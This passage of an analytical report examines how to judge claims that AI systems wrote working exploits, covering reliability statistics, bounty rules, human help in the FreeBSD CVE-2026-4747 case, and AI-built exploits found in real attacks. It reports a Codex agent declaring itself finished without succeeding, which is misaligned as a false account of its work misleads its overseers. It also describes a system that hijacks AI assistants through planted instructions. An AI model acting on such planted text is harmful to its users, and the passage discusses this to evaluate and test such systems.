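The other common reason is the layout of memory. Many exploits depend on predicting where the program has stored a piece of data. Other programs keep claiming and releasing memory, so the prediction may be right one minute and wrong the next. This makes many Linux kernel exploits "notoriously unreliable", as Zeng and colleagues put it. They also note that a busy machine moves programs between its processors more often, which can make an exploit fail. A test on an idle machine may therefore overstate how often the exploit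 would work on a server with thousands of users.

Testing an exploit is a better guide to its reliability than expert opinion. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had written an average of 24 kernel exploits each, then used 17 real vulnerabilities to test the common methods of making exploits more reliable. Many of the experts' opinions about these methods were wrong. A resolver should be just as wary of descriptions without numbers, such as "very stable", which appears in The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* about an exploit for a flaw that an AI had helped to find.

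What happens after a failure also matters. Suppose an exploit succeeds in 30% of runs. If its failures are harmless, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly get in. If every failure crashes the target and ends the attack, the attacker's chance stays at 30%. If half of the failures do this, the chance is about 46%. A crash may also alert the victim, who can then look for the cause.

Shehada and Qian found the same pattern in their 17 exploits. The seven that worked in all ten runs either didn't depend on chance or could check the conditions first and retry safely. The two least reliable, which worked three times and once in ten runs, depended on very precise timing or on memory that the rest of the system kept disturbing.

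A question that sets a success rate also has to define a run, because some exploits retry automatically. An exploit might fail 19 times without reporting it, then succeed on the twentieth try, all within a minute of launch. It is reasonable to count this as one successful run, provided the question sets a time limit and the target doesn't crash during the retries.

### What Google's programmes require

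Under the earlier version of the rules for its kernelCTF programme, Google paid a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit against its main Linux target, with no minimum success rate. It paid a further $10,000, the "stability bonus", for exploits that captured the secret in at least 90% of runs. An automated system measured this by running the submitted exploit repeatedly.

The rules were stricter for the target with experimental defences, where Google accepted only exploits that worked at least 70% of the time. One of those defences arranges memory partly at random, so a single success might be luck. A high success rate is evidence that the exploit gets around the defence.

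To be accepted by v8CTF, Google's programme for exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, an exploit had to succeed at least 80% of the time and run in less than five minutes on average, under the rule quoted in Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome's V8 engine, Google Cloud's KVM*. The programme opened on 6 October 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*.

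A question that resolves Yes if "Google pays a bounty for an AI-written exploit" could therefore require 80% reliability, 70% or no minimum, depending on the programme.

### How many runs are enough

Even an automated test gives only an estimate of an exploit's reliability, and ten runs give a rough one. The table shows Shehada and Qian's results with the 95% confidence intervals they calculated, roughly the range of true reliabilities consistent with each result.

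| Successes in ten runs | Number of exploits | Range for the true reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 72–100% |
| 9 | 5 | 60–98% |
| 8 | 3 | 49–94% |
| 3 | 1 | 11–60% |
| 1 | 1 | 2–40% |

An exploit that works in all ten runs may still fail more than a quarter of the time. The ranges for eight, nine and ten successes overlap so much that the test can't reliably rank those 15 exploits.

Showing with 95% confidence that an exploit is at least 90% reliable takes 29 successes in a row. If the true reliability were exactly 90%, the chance of 29 straight successes would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7%. For 28 it would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. A less reliable exploit would have an even smaller chance of reaching 29. At the same confidence level, showing 80% reliability takes 14 straight successes, and showing 50% takes five.

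These figures assume that the runs are independent. That is reasonable if every run starts on a fresh copy of the target, but not if the tester reuses a machine that earlier runs have altered.

A test can also be too strict. An exploit that works 95% of the time exceeds the standard, but it has only a 23% chance of working 29 times in a row. The next table shows the chance that exploits with different true reliabilities would pass under each of four possible rules.

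| Rule | 30% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 3 runs | 66% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| At least 9 in 10 | Under 1% | 38% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 29 in 29 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 5% | 75% |
| At least 45 in 46 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 5% | 92% |

The top row matches Pwn2Own, where Trend Micro allows three tries and requires one success. An exploit that fails on most tries can still have a good chance of winning there, unless its first failure does something the contestant can't undo. A Pwn2Own win is therefore poor evidence that an exploit works often.

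The 9-in-10 rule is popular because it requires few runs and sounds like 90%, but more than a third of exploits with 80% reliability would pass, and about a quarter of those with 90% reliability would fail. Allowing one failure in 46 runs is a better test than requiring 29 successes in a row. An exploit that is barely 90% reliable has about the same chance of passing either test, but an excellent one is less likely to fail the 46-run test by bad luck. If each run takes ten minutes, a computer can do all 46 overnight, in less than eight hours.

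Whichever rule a question uses, the criteria should refer to the count of successes and not to the true success rate, which nobody can observe. If the criterion is "at least 90% reliable", two resolvers could disagree about whether nine successes in ten are enough. Wording such as "succeeds in at least nine of the first ten complete runs" avoids that disagreement. Forecasters can allow for the luck involved when they estimate the probability.

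### Which threshold suits which question

If the question is whether something has ever happened, one success under a sound check is enough. Requiring nine successes in ten attempts would change the meaning of "Has an AI ever written a working exploit for Chrome?" An exploit that works half the time would almost certainly fail that test, and the question would resolve No, which would mislead most readers.

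A question about practical danger should specify how often the exploit must succeed, and the right rate depends on the attack. A criminal with millions of possible victims can tolerate frequent failures. The worm study's threshold for an "elite exploit" is ten million systems, and an exploit that worked one time in fifty would succeed on 200,000 of them. A spy who wants to enter one laptop unnoticed might not use an exploit that crashes the machine one time in five. A question about that kind of attack should limit how often the exploit crashes the machine as well as how often it fails.

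The question should also specify which version of the exploit the tester will run, because reliability can improve quickly. Shehada and Qian asked their AI to improve the five exploits that had worked less than 80% of the time. One went from four successes in ten runs to ten in ten for $7.76 of computing, while another still worked only three times in ten after $305. The number of exploits with at least 80% reliability rose from 12 to 15, so a question asking whether at least 15 would reach that level could have resolved either way, depending on when somebody ran the test. An exploit that works only occasionally when a company announces it may also become reliable later.

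Some questions are about the AI rather than a particular exploit, such as whether a model can "usually" exploit a newly patched flaw. These questions need a development success rate and a limit on the time and money for each attempt.

### How consistently an AI succeeds

The largest test of consistency in Xiao and colleagues' N-day study measured crashes, not full exploits. They gave three Anthropic models 50 attempts to trigger each of 18 patched Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

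Fifty successes out of 50 are strong evidence of a true success rate above 90%, but only for causing a crash with that particular flaw. To write full exploits, the models had three attempts at each flaw they could already use to cause a crash, and one success was enough. Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits therefore show which flaws it could exploit at least once in three attempts. By the same calculation as for Pwn2Own, an AI that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on a flaw will succeed at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time.

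The choice of measure changes how the models compare. In an earlier test with three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered 14 flaws at least once and Opus 4.8 triggered 11, so they looked fairly close. By the stricter measure, success in all 50 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on one.

Counting every task that an AI solves in any of several attempts will raise its score, but the size of the increase is hard to predict. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to trigger 100 Linux flaws, then repeated the whole test. The agents triggered 56 flaws in the first round and 52 in the second, with 63 triggered in at least one round and 45 in both. Further attempts on the remaining 37 added one more. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on their kernel tasks, each of which required a single step towards control, and gave it a proof of concept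 to start from.

| Test | Solved in one round | Solved at least once | Expected if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Linux crashes, two rounds | 52 to 56 | 63 | 79 |
| 25 Linux kernel tasks, five rounds | 8 to 13 | 21 | 23 |
| 20 Windows kernel tasks, five rounds | 3 to 6 | 7 | 15 |

The last column shows the score that repeated attempts would produce if the AI had the same chance of success on every task. On Jang and colleagues' Linux tasks, the actual score was close to this, so luck largely determined which tasks the AI solved in any one round. On their Windows tasks it was far lower, because the AI could solve a few tasks fairly often and most of them never. A resolver therefore can't calculate a five-attempt score from a one-attempt score, or the reverse. Either the claimant has to report both scores or the question has to specify one.

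The success rate also depends on what counts as a separate attempt. Jang and colleagues let the AI submit many versions within one session and counted the session as a success if any of them passed. They treat this as a single attempt, since the AI learns from each rejection. A company could truthfully describe the same session as one success in one attempt or one success in 30 submissions.

### When only the best attempt is public

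A claimant who tries many times and publishes only the best result can make an unreliable exploit look reliable. Suppose an AI writes 20 exploits that each work half the time, and the company runs each one five times. There is a 47% chance that at least one will succeed in all five runs. The company could then truthfully announce an exploit that worked every time it was run.

The remedy is to test the exploit again after choosing it. The five runs the company used to choose it should not count, because it was chosen partly for lucky results. If its true reliability is 50%, it has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five new runs.

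Repeating a test until the exploit passes causes the same problem. The kernelCTF rules allowed "a sane amount of re-runs" when measuring reliability, which is sensible if the testing equipment has broken down. But an exploit that works 80% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a single 9-in-10 test and a 76% chance of passing at least one of three. A question should count the first complete set of runs and allow another only for a fault unrelated to the exploit.

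Even honest researchers can find it hard to decide which failures to leave out. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into three deliberately vulnerable services. A Claude model broke into all three in 61 of its 100 attempts, but errors on the provider's servers cut short 32 of the others. Without those 32, its success rate would be 61 out of 68, or 90%. The 90% rate is the better guide to what the model can do, although 61% better reflects what a customer would have got that week. In *MobileCybench*, the AI provider's safety rules caused a few failures by stopping the agent from building an exploit. Those failures are evidence about the safeguards rather than the model's skill.

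The success rate also depends on which flaws are counted. Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits cover 45% of the 38 flaws that the AI managed to trigger, but only 11% of the 152 it tried to trigger. They report both percentages, but a press release would probably use the higher one.

### What attempts and costs add

Cost figures can be selective in the same way. In Shehada and Qian's study, the median successful exploit cost $321 in computing. Failed attempts cost $20,692 in total, and successful ones $6,488. Including failed attempts and the cost of choosing the flaws, Shehada and Qian calculated a cost of $1,692 per working exploit, about five times the median. An attacker couldn't plan on spending only $321 per exploit, because nobody knows beforehand which flaws will work.

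Kovacs reported that OpenAI's Linux project cost about $1.2 million for 948 flaws, or roughly $1,280 each. This is the total cost divided by the number of successes, so it is more comparable to the $1,692 figure than to the $321 one. The same is true of the roughly $2,000 per Windows exploit that Xiao and colleagues give for Mythos Preview.

Budgets also limit the success rate. Shehada and Qian stopped each attempt when it reached $1,250, and 16 of their 21 failures ended that way. In two of those 16, the AI had already gained full control during development but ran out of money while trying to pass the final check. With a higher limit, the AI might have exploited more than 17 flaws, perhaps at a higher average cost.

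You can't tell how often an AI succeeds from its cost per exploit. A system that spends $20 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time spends an average of $2,000 per exploit, and so does one that spends $1,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time. An attacker who can check for success automatically may not care which system they use. But if a forecasting question allows ten attempts, the cheaper system has about a 10% chance of producing an exploit, while the more expensive one is almost certain to. This is why Sajadi and colleagues report the average number of attempts per success alongside the share of flaws exploited. A company that announces an AI-written exploit should likewise publish both the number of attempts and the total cost.

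## How much human help rules out a claim of autonomous development?

The number of attempts and their total cost don't show what people did to help one succeed. When Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview exploited a flaw "fully autonomously", they mean that nobody took part after the initial request. That definition is clear, but an exploit would still meet it if the request contained a complete plan.

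The information people supplied is a more useful test than the amount of help they gave. Human help should disqualify a claim if it did part of the work that the question credits to the AI. For example, giving the AI a public advisory is acceptable if the question is about exploiting known flaws, but not if it is about whether an AI can break in by itself.

### Eight ways to help

The rulings below are for a question that asks whether an AI developed a working exploit for a named target on its own.

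| What a person does | Suggested ruling | The opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the target | Allowed | An easy target makes success much more likely |
| Supplies the flaw or a crashing input | Disqualifies, unless the question is about known flaws | Real attackers also start from public patches |
| Builds the scaffold | Allowed if it is general and finished beforehand | The scaffold may do work that people credit to the model |
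| Writes expert instructions | General advice allowed, advice about this target's flaws not | Every request contains some expertise |
| Gives hints during the run | Disqualifies | The AI might have succeeded anyway |
| Chooses among outputs | Allowed for finished exploits, not for promising failures | Choosing isn't writing |
| Repairs the code | Disqualifies if the exploit's logic changes | Programmers fix each other's slips all the time |
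| Fits the exploit to the target | Allowed for file paths and network addresses | Fitting can be the hardest part |

Choosing the target should count least against a claim of autonomous development, because human hackers are usually told what to attack too. A person could make the task easier by picking an easy target, but this isn't a concern when the forecasting question names the target.

### What supplied information is worth

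*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much advance information about a flaw helps an AI. The researchers collected 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects and asked AI agents for an input that would crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Such an input is a proof of concept, not an exploit. The benchmark has four levels of information, and the researchers ran one agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at all four.

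| Level | What the agent receives besides the vulnerable source code | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.5% |
| 1 | A description of the flaw, such as its type, cause and rough location | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of where the program was when a known input crashed it | 13.1% |
| 3 | All of that, plus the patch and the fixed source code | 17.1% |

The agent scored almost five times as high with all the information as with none. That ratio overstates the effect somewhat, because an agent at Level 0 may look for any flaw but gets credit only for the one the researchers had in mind. Between Levels 1 and 3, where the agent always knew which flaw to look for, its score still nearly doubled.

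According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026 and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. But most published results are for Level 1, so a company that announces "90% on CyberGym" has usually told its AI what was wrong with each program and roughly where. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from the same university group, includes fewer software flaws (920) but covers more of the process, from finding a flaw to patching it.

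Newer models still benefit from being told about the flaw. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects for building AI agents. Their system succeeded 88.0% of the time in "exploit-only" mode, where it received a description of the flaw and the goal of the attack, and 59.3% of the time in "end-to-end" mode, where it had to find the flaw first. Here too, only the intended flaw counted, although the system also found eight others. In one end-to-end run, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the system never found the intended route into the program.

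A press release could truthfully give either figure as the system's success rate at "exploiting real vulnerabilities". The exploit-only figure suits a question about attacks on public flaws. Such a question should allow the AI to read the advisory and the patch and list exactly what else it may have.

### Scaffolds and instructions

Liang and colleagues also compared two scaffolds around the same OpenAI model. The model succeeded end to end 59.3% of the time in the researchers' scaffold and 38.4% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Part of the difference came from the amount of computing used, because the success rate in Codex rose to 46.3% when it could use as many tokens per task as the researchers' scaffold. The remaining 13 points came from how the researchers had organised the work.

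flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) argues against ignoring such help: "The scaffold is the story." This is a good reason to credit the result to the model and scaffold together, but not to call it human work. People who build a scaffold before anyone knows of the flaw can't put the answer into it. Human hackers also use tools that other people wrote.

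The exception is a scaffold that contains knowledge of attacks. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues' system tried to hijack AI assistants by planting instructions in the material they read. It succeeded 79.2% of the time when it started from example attacks the researchers had curated, and 49.6% of the time when they replaced these with examples from other research projects. A resolver should therefore read whatever comes with the scaffold, and treat general examples as background knowledge but an example written for the target in the question as a hint.

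Instructions can also be a form of human help. ExploitGym gave every agent the same request, but Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. That file may explain some of its lead over GPT-5.5, so a reader would need to see it before attributing the lead to a difference between the models.

Some instructions help without containing any expertise. In 92 of the 216 Codex runs in the AgentXploit experiment, the model stopped and declared itself finished without having succeeded, and 88 of those runs had computing budget left. When the researchers raised the token limit fourfold and told Codex to keep going until it succeeded or ran out of tokens, its success rate rose from 38.4% to 45.8%. A person who types "continue" can have the same effect. This shouldn't disqualify a claim, because an automatic message would work just as well, but it breaks a rule that forbids all human involvement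 after the start. A question writer who wants that stricter rule should state it in the question.

### One flaw, two accounts

The FreeBSD file-server flaw is the best public case for comparing an AI that had human guidance with one that reportedly had none. FreeBSD's maintainers announced the flaw, CVE-2026-4747, on 26 March 2026 and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Two accounts of how Claude had exploited it then appeared.

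Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) reports that its researchers asked Claude for an exploit at 9:45 a.m. on 29 March and by 5 p.m. had one that gave an attacker on the network full control of the machine. Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the person prompting it was away from the keyboard for much of the time. "Claude wrote everything itself", according to the post, which also lists the 44 prompts the person typed.

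Most of the prompts set the goal, dealt with the test machine, asked for tidier code or a clearer write-up, or told Claude to carry on. A few did more:

| Prompt | What the person did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gave Claude the public advisory |
| 12 | Pointed out that the kernel doesn't randomise its memory addresses |
| 15 | Told Claude to read another working exploit to see how it handled one step |
| 19 | Laid out the order in which to tackle the stages |
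| 24 and 25 | Rejected approaches that an attacker outside the machine couldn't use |
| 29 | Insisted on default settings when Claude wanted to change one |

Prompts 24, 25 and 29 mostly enforced the rules, which an automatic success check could also have done. However, an expert who rejects a dead end immediately may save the AI hours. Prompt 12 told Claude something it could have looked up. Prompt 15 is the most serious, because it gave Claude a worked solution to part of the problem. Calif counts a closely related step among the six problems Claude solved. Only a comparison of the two exploits would show how much Claude reused.

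Calif's session is strong evidence that an AI can write a working exploit for a known flaw with some expert guidance, but it wasn't autonomous development. In the subtitle of its write-up, Calif calls the result, to its knowledge, the first remote kernel exploit "both discovered and exploited by an AI". That claim is defensible only if it combines Anthropic's discovery of the flaw with Calif's separate session, which began from the resulting advisory.

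Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the flaw and exploited it without human involvement after the initial request. The model ran in the same scaffold they had used on other software. In that scaffold, the model ranks a program's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw, and each copy of the model then gets a different file. They added only a request amounting to "please write exploits so we can submit the highest severity ones." The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours before delivering the exploit.

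If this account is complete, the claim passes every test in the table. Nobody told the model which part of FreeBSD to attack. flyingpenguin writes that a person pointed the model at the faulty component, but the evidence in the post supports only the conclusion that a person chose FreeBSD.

flyingpenguin's summary of emails from Carlini does raise one doubt. According to the post, Carlini adapted a scaffold from Linux to FreeBSD, and the model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then pointed the model at a separate scaffold for writing exploits. The Anthropic post describes "the exact same scaffold" with one extra prompt. Starting a second stage adds no information about the flaw, so it wouldn't change the ruling suggested here. But it would mean that a person took part after the initial request, which Anthropic's own definition excludes. A log would settle the matter,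 whereas a resolver now has a company's summary and a critic's paraphrase.

Carlini and colleagues also write that Opus 4.6 "required human guidance" to exploit this flaw, apparently referring to Calif's work. Calif's prompts show that Claude received guidance, but not that it needed it. Testing whether it did would require rerunning Opus 4.6 without prompts 12, 15 and 19. The two cases also differ in model, scaffold and starting information, so they are weak evidence of how much better Mythos Preview is.

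A resolver should also check how much of an exploit the word "autonomously" covers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in several browsers and built a first exploit for each on its own. The researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". The most alarming result, a web page that let an attacker write to the core of the visitor's operating system, came from this joint work.

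### How small a useful hint can be

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described how quickly attackers react to security fixes. His website received suspicious requests within about ten minutes of a fix being posted for discussion, according to Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Madhavapeddy then tried to find the exploit with his own AI agents, using DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task. The agents found it "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

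This is one person's experience, and he already knew what the flaw was. The quoted passages don't compare these agents with others that had no hint, so they show that a rumour was enough but not whether the agents needed one. The suspicious requests are evidence that somebody was watching the project, but they don't show that an AI had written an exploit.

A rumour can be so valuable because searching is expensive. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs to look for flaws in OpenBSD, another operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, though they add that this figure makes sense only with hindsight. Someone who knew the right file could have supplied that hindsight by naming it. The saving would have been very large, though somewhat less than 400-fold, because the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings.

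The length of a hint is therefore a poor guide to its value, and a rule that allows "minor hints" will cause arguments. A simpler rule is to disqualify any run in which a person gave the AI a hint about the flaw or the exploit. A claimant who thinks the hint made no difference can run the AI again without it and submit that result.

It also matters whether the person knew the answer. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* describes an audit that began with a single request to examine FreeBSD's network code. The request gave several examples, including "any storage target". Claude reported 39 findings, and three of them, all in a storage-target module, led to working exploits. The person had named the right general area, but as one of many and before anyone had found the flaws. A question could reasonably allow this kind of expert guidance, but the same request from someone who had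 already seen the flaw would leak the answer.

### Copying an exploit that already exists

An AI can also get decisive help from people who don't know they are giving it. Calif published its complete FreeBSD exploit, so any AI with web access could have downloaded it since then, and later models may have it in their training data. A test on this flaw was informative in March 2026 but is almost useless now, unless the question is only whether an AI can obtain an exploit.

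That weaker question measures access to exploits rather than the ability to develop them, so a search engine could have passed. Some people would still accept it, since a victim doesn't care whether the attacker's code is original.

Blocking the internet prevents an AI from looking up the answer during the test. The version of *CyberGym* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, blocks internet access, which also prevents the agent from installing new software. The AI company Turing removes patches, advisories and the history of code changes from its test machines. Neither measure removes what a model learned in training.

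Testing a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends guards against memorisation. The testing company Vals AI bases its benchmark on flaws collected after the period CyberGym originally covered. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't have memorised a public exploit for it.

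Wang, Shi and colleagues compared each model's CyberGym results on flaws from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, so memory doesn't seem to have helped it. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws but only 5.6% of the newer ones. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, and there were only 142 newer flaws. They found no statistically significant effect for any model, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest one.

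Another approach is to disguise the program. Liang and colleagues took 20 of their tasks, renamed the functions and variables, removed the programmers' comments and moved the files. Their system located only slightly fewer of the flaws (68.3%, down from 71.7%), so it wasn't relying much on familiar names. A model that had memorised the faulty logic could still have recognised it.

Zero-days are the strongest protection, because nobody has published the answer. Carlini and colleagues write that "we can be certain" a model didn't get such a flaw from its training data, but the FreeBSD case suggests that this is a little too strong. According to flyingpenguin, FreeBSD's faulty code had the same origin as code at MIT, which fixed its copy in 2007. The post concludes that Mythos Preview merely retrieved the old fix, but offers no evidence of this. Even if the fix helped the model find the flaw,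 it wasn't an exploit for FreeBSD. Still, a flaw that is new in one program may already be known in another, so a resolver should also search for published work on related code.

### Testing the unedited output

The remaining kinds of help come after the AI has produced something. Choosing among finished exploits doesn't rule out a claim of autonomous development. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and the model picked 40 to exploit. More than half of those attempts succeeded, and the researchers chose two to publish. Their choice affects how impressive the examples look but not who developed them.

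The rule for a verifier's repairs also applies to changes the claimant made earlier. The resolver should run the last version of the exploit in the transcript, unchanged, rather than the file the company submitted. If it works, later edits don't matter. If it fails, the resolver should compare the two files and separate transport edits, such as a corrected folder name or web address, from substance edits, which change how the exploit uses the flaw.

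The resolver then makes only the transport edits to the AI's version and runs it again. If it works, the AI developed the exploit. If it works only with the substance edits, a person supplied part of it. The size of an edit doesn't matter, because correcting a single digit in a memory address may be the difference between a crash and full control. While working on the FreeBSD exploit, Claude found and corrected errors in some of its own memory measurements. If a person had made that correction, it would have been a substance edit.

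This is harsh on an AI whose exploit fails because of a missing bracket. The fair solution is to give the AI the error message and let it fix the code. The message comes from the computer, so it isn't human help, and most scaffolds pass such messages on automatically.

The same test can detect copying. If a published exploit works on the target with only transport edits, an AI that submits something very similar has shown little ability to develop exploits.

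People can also fit the target to the exploit. Calif's FreeBSD exploit shuts down one of the server's worker threads in each of its 15 rounds, and FreeBSD starts eight threads per processor, so the test machine needed at least two processors. Most servers have that many, so the requirement excludes few real targets, but it belongs in the target specification.

### Three borderline cases

The invented browser Heron can show how these rules work when the answer isn't obvious.

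Suppose an AI's exploit for Heron 20 fails on the resolver's laptop and works only after the company's engineer changes both the web address from which it loads a file and a number that gives a position in memory. The address affects only how the exploit is delivered, but the number is part of the exploit's substance, so the submitted exploit fails the test. It fails even if the engineer is right that the wrong number was the company's fault because the AI had practised on a slightly different build. The company can give the AI the correct build and let it find the number itself.

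In another case, an AI examines 12 parts of Heron and reports that all of them are safe. A person asks, "Are you sure about the font reader?" The AI looks again, finds a flaw there and exploits it. The question contains no technical advice, but if the person asked it because they knew about the flaw, it revealed the location and should disqualify the run. If a script had asked the same question about all 12 parts, it would have revealed nothing. The exchange about the font reader would look identical in both transcripts, so the resolver has to read the rest to see whether the other parts got the same question.

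The hardest case is one where an expert chooses which of the AI's attempts to continue. For example, an AI writes 30 exploits, and none of them works. An expert reads them all and gives the most promising one to a second copy of the AI, which finishes it. An AI wrote every line, and the exploit works without human edits. The claim should still fail if the question rules out expert help, because the expert decided which of the 30 ideas the AI pursued. The claim would succeed if all 30 had gone to fresh copies of the AI and an automatic check had found the one that worked. A question that depends only on who wrote the code should resolve Yes in both cases.

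### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript is usually the best evidence of authorship, because it shows how each version of the exploit came about. It can't show what a person knew or what happened in other sessions, and a company that controls the log can alter it.

Calif was unusually open, but its list of FreeBSD prompts isn't a complete transcript. The last two prompts ask Claude for a record of everything the person had typed, so the list appears to be Claude's reconstruction. Prompts 18 and 30 are identical, including a typo. The person may have pasted the message twice, or Claude may have repeated it by mistake. The list also leaves out Claude's replies, so when prompt 24 begins "nope that wont work", a reader can't see what Claude had proposed.

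An honest summary can still mislead. Calif writes that Claude produced two exploits and that "both worked on the first try". This must refer to the finished versions, since the same post describes wrong measurements and repeated crashes. The second exploit also seems to have come from somewhere else, because Calif describes "another exploit privately shared with us" that needed six rounds instead of 15. Anthropic later described a six-round exploit by Mythos Preview that ended in the same way, and it may well be the same one. A resolver who relied on flyingpenguin's post, which credits both of Calif's exploits to Opus 4.6, might therefore count a Mythos Preview exploit as evidence about the older model.

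A short transcript may be the most misleading kind. A person could work with an AI on Monday until they understood exactly how to exploit a flaw, then open a new session on Tuesday and put everything they had learned into the first message. Tuesday's transcript would contain one prompt and no hints during the run, and it would meet Anthropic's definition of full autonomy. A resolver should therefore ask for every session on the same target, including the failures, and read the opening request most carefully.

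If doubts remain, someone can give the same model the same opening request several times. If the AI succeeds in 30% of its attempts, ten new attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one exploit. If it succeeds in only 5%, all ten will fail about 60% of the time, so ten failures wouldn't refute the original claim. The model may also refuse. One reader commented under Calif's post that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had declined to write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. A claimant that wants others to repeat its result should therefore arrange for the verifier to have the same model access as its own staff had.

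## How can a resolver judge an exploit found in a real attack?

When an exploit turns up in a real attack, the attacker is usually hiding and won't give a verifier transcripts or access to the model. The evidence belongs to a security company, an AI company or a government, which may publish very little of it. Outsiders can rarely work out a success rate, because failed attempts may have gone unnoticed.

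Unlike a laboratory demonstration, a real attack isn't open to the objection that researchers switched off the target's defences. If investigators recover the exploit, a verifier can test it like any other. It is much harder to establish whether an AI wrote the exploit and whether humans helped, as two reports from Google and one from Anthropic show.

### A zero-day with an invented severity score

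The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a script that targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password (such as a code sent to a phone), but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

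Based on the script itself, Google's analysts had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to support both the discovery of the flaw and its "weaponization". The script was full of explanatory comments like those in a programming lesson, and it included a severity score that an AI had apparently made up. It also had a tidy, textbook layout with detailed help menus, which the analysts consider typical of the code that language models learn from. They didn't believe the criminals had used Google's own Gemini.

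The invented score is probably the best of these clues. No official score can exist for a flaw that the maintainers don't know about, and a criminal has little use for one. But all the clues concern the text of the script, and at least three histories could have produced that text:

- An AI found the flaw and wrote the exploit.
- A person found the flaw and asked an AI to write the exploit.
- A person did both and asked an AI to tidy the code.

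Google's analysts also point to the type of flaw. A programmer had written an exception into the software that contradicted its two-factor authentication rule. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while traditional tools that look for crashes tend to miss them. The type of flaw therefore makes it more plausible that an AI found it, but a person reading the code could have noticed it too.

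AI-style comments in an exploit script are only weak evidence that an AI found the flaw. Suppose a resolver initially thinks an AI and a person are equally likely to have found it. To use invented percentages, such comments might appear in 95% of scripts for flaws found by an AI, but also in 60% of scripts for flaws found by a person, because so many programmers now let AI write their code. Seeing the comments would then raise the probability that an AI found the flaw from 50% to only 61%.

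Google didn't name the criminals, the tool or the AI model. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, wrote that there were "good reasons" for not disclosing more, according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). An obvious one would be to protect users who hadn't installed the fix. Without these details, an outsider can't get a copy of the right software and test the exploit.

It isn't clear that the exploit worked. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it "working" in the headline but reports that the criminals' errors "likely interfered with successful use". Google's analysts suggest instead that the attack may never have happened because they discovered the exploit first. Their summary describes the criminals as "using" the exploit and, in the next sentence, as having "planned to use it".

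The claim also became stronger as reporters repeated it. Google's analysts wrote that they "believe" AI was involved, and SiliconANGLE called this the "first confirmed case". SC Media's headline, *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild*, is more careful about the AI's role, but many readers would take "in the wild" to mean that an attack had happened. A resolver should therefore use the company's own words to decide what it claimed.

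### A framework on an exposed server

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. That changed with the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

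The evidence came from a staging server, where attackers keep tools and stolen data. Its operator had left it exposed. It held a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, including leading models and others that ran locally. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. These are N-day exploits, since they target flaws that already have a patch.

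Google's analysts concluded that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Their report is based partly on what they saw on the server and partly on inference.

| Found on the server | Inferred from it | Why the inference could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The framework and its settings | Nobody took part in finding or exploiting the flaws | A program's code shows what it was built to do, not what people did while it ran |
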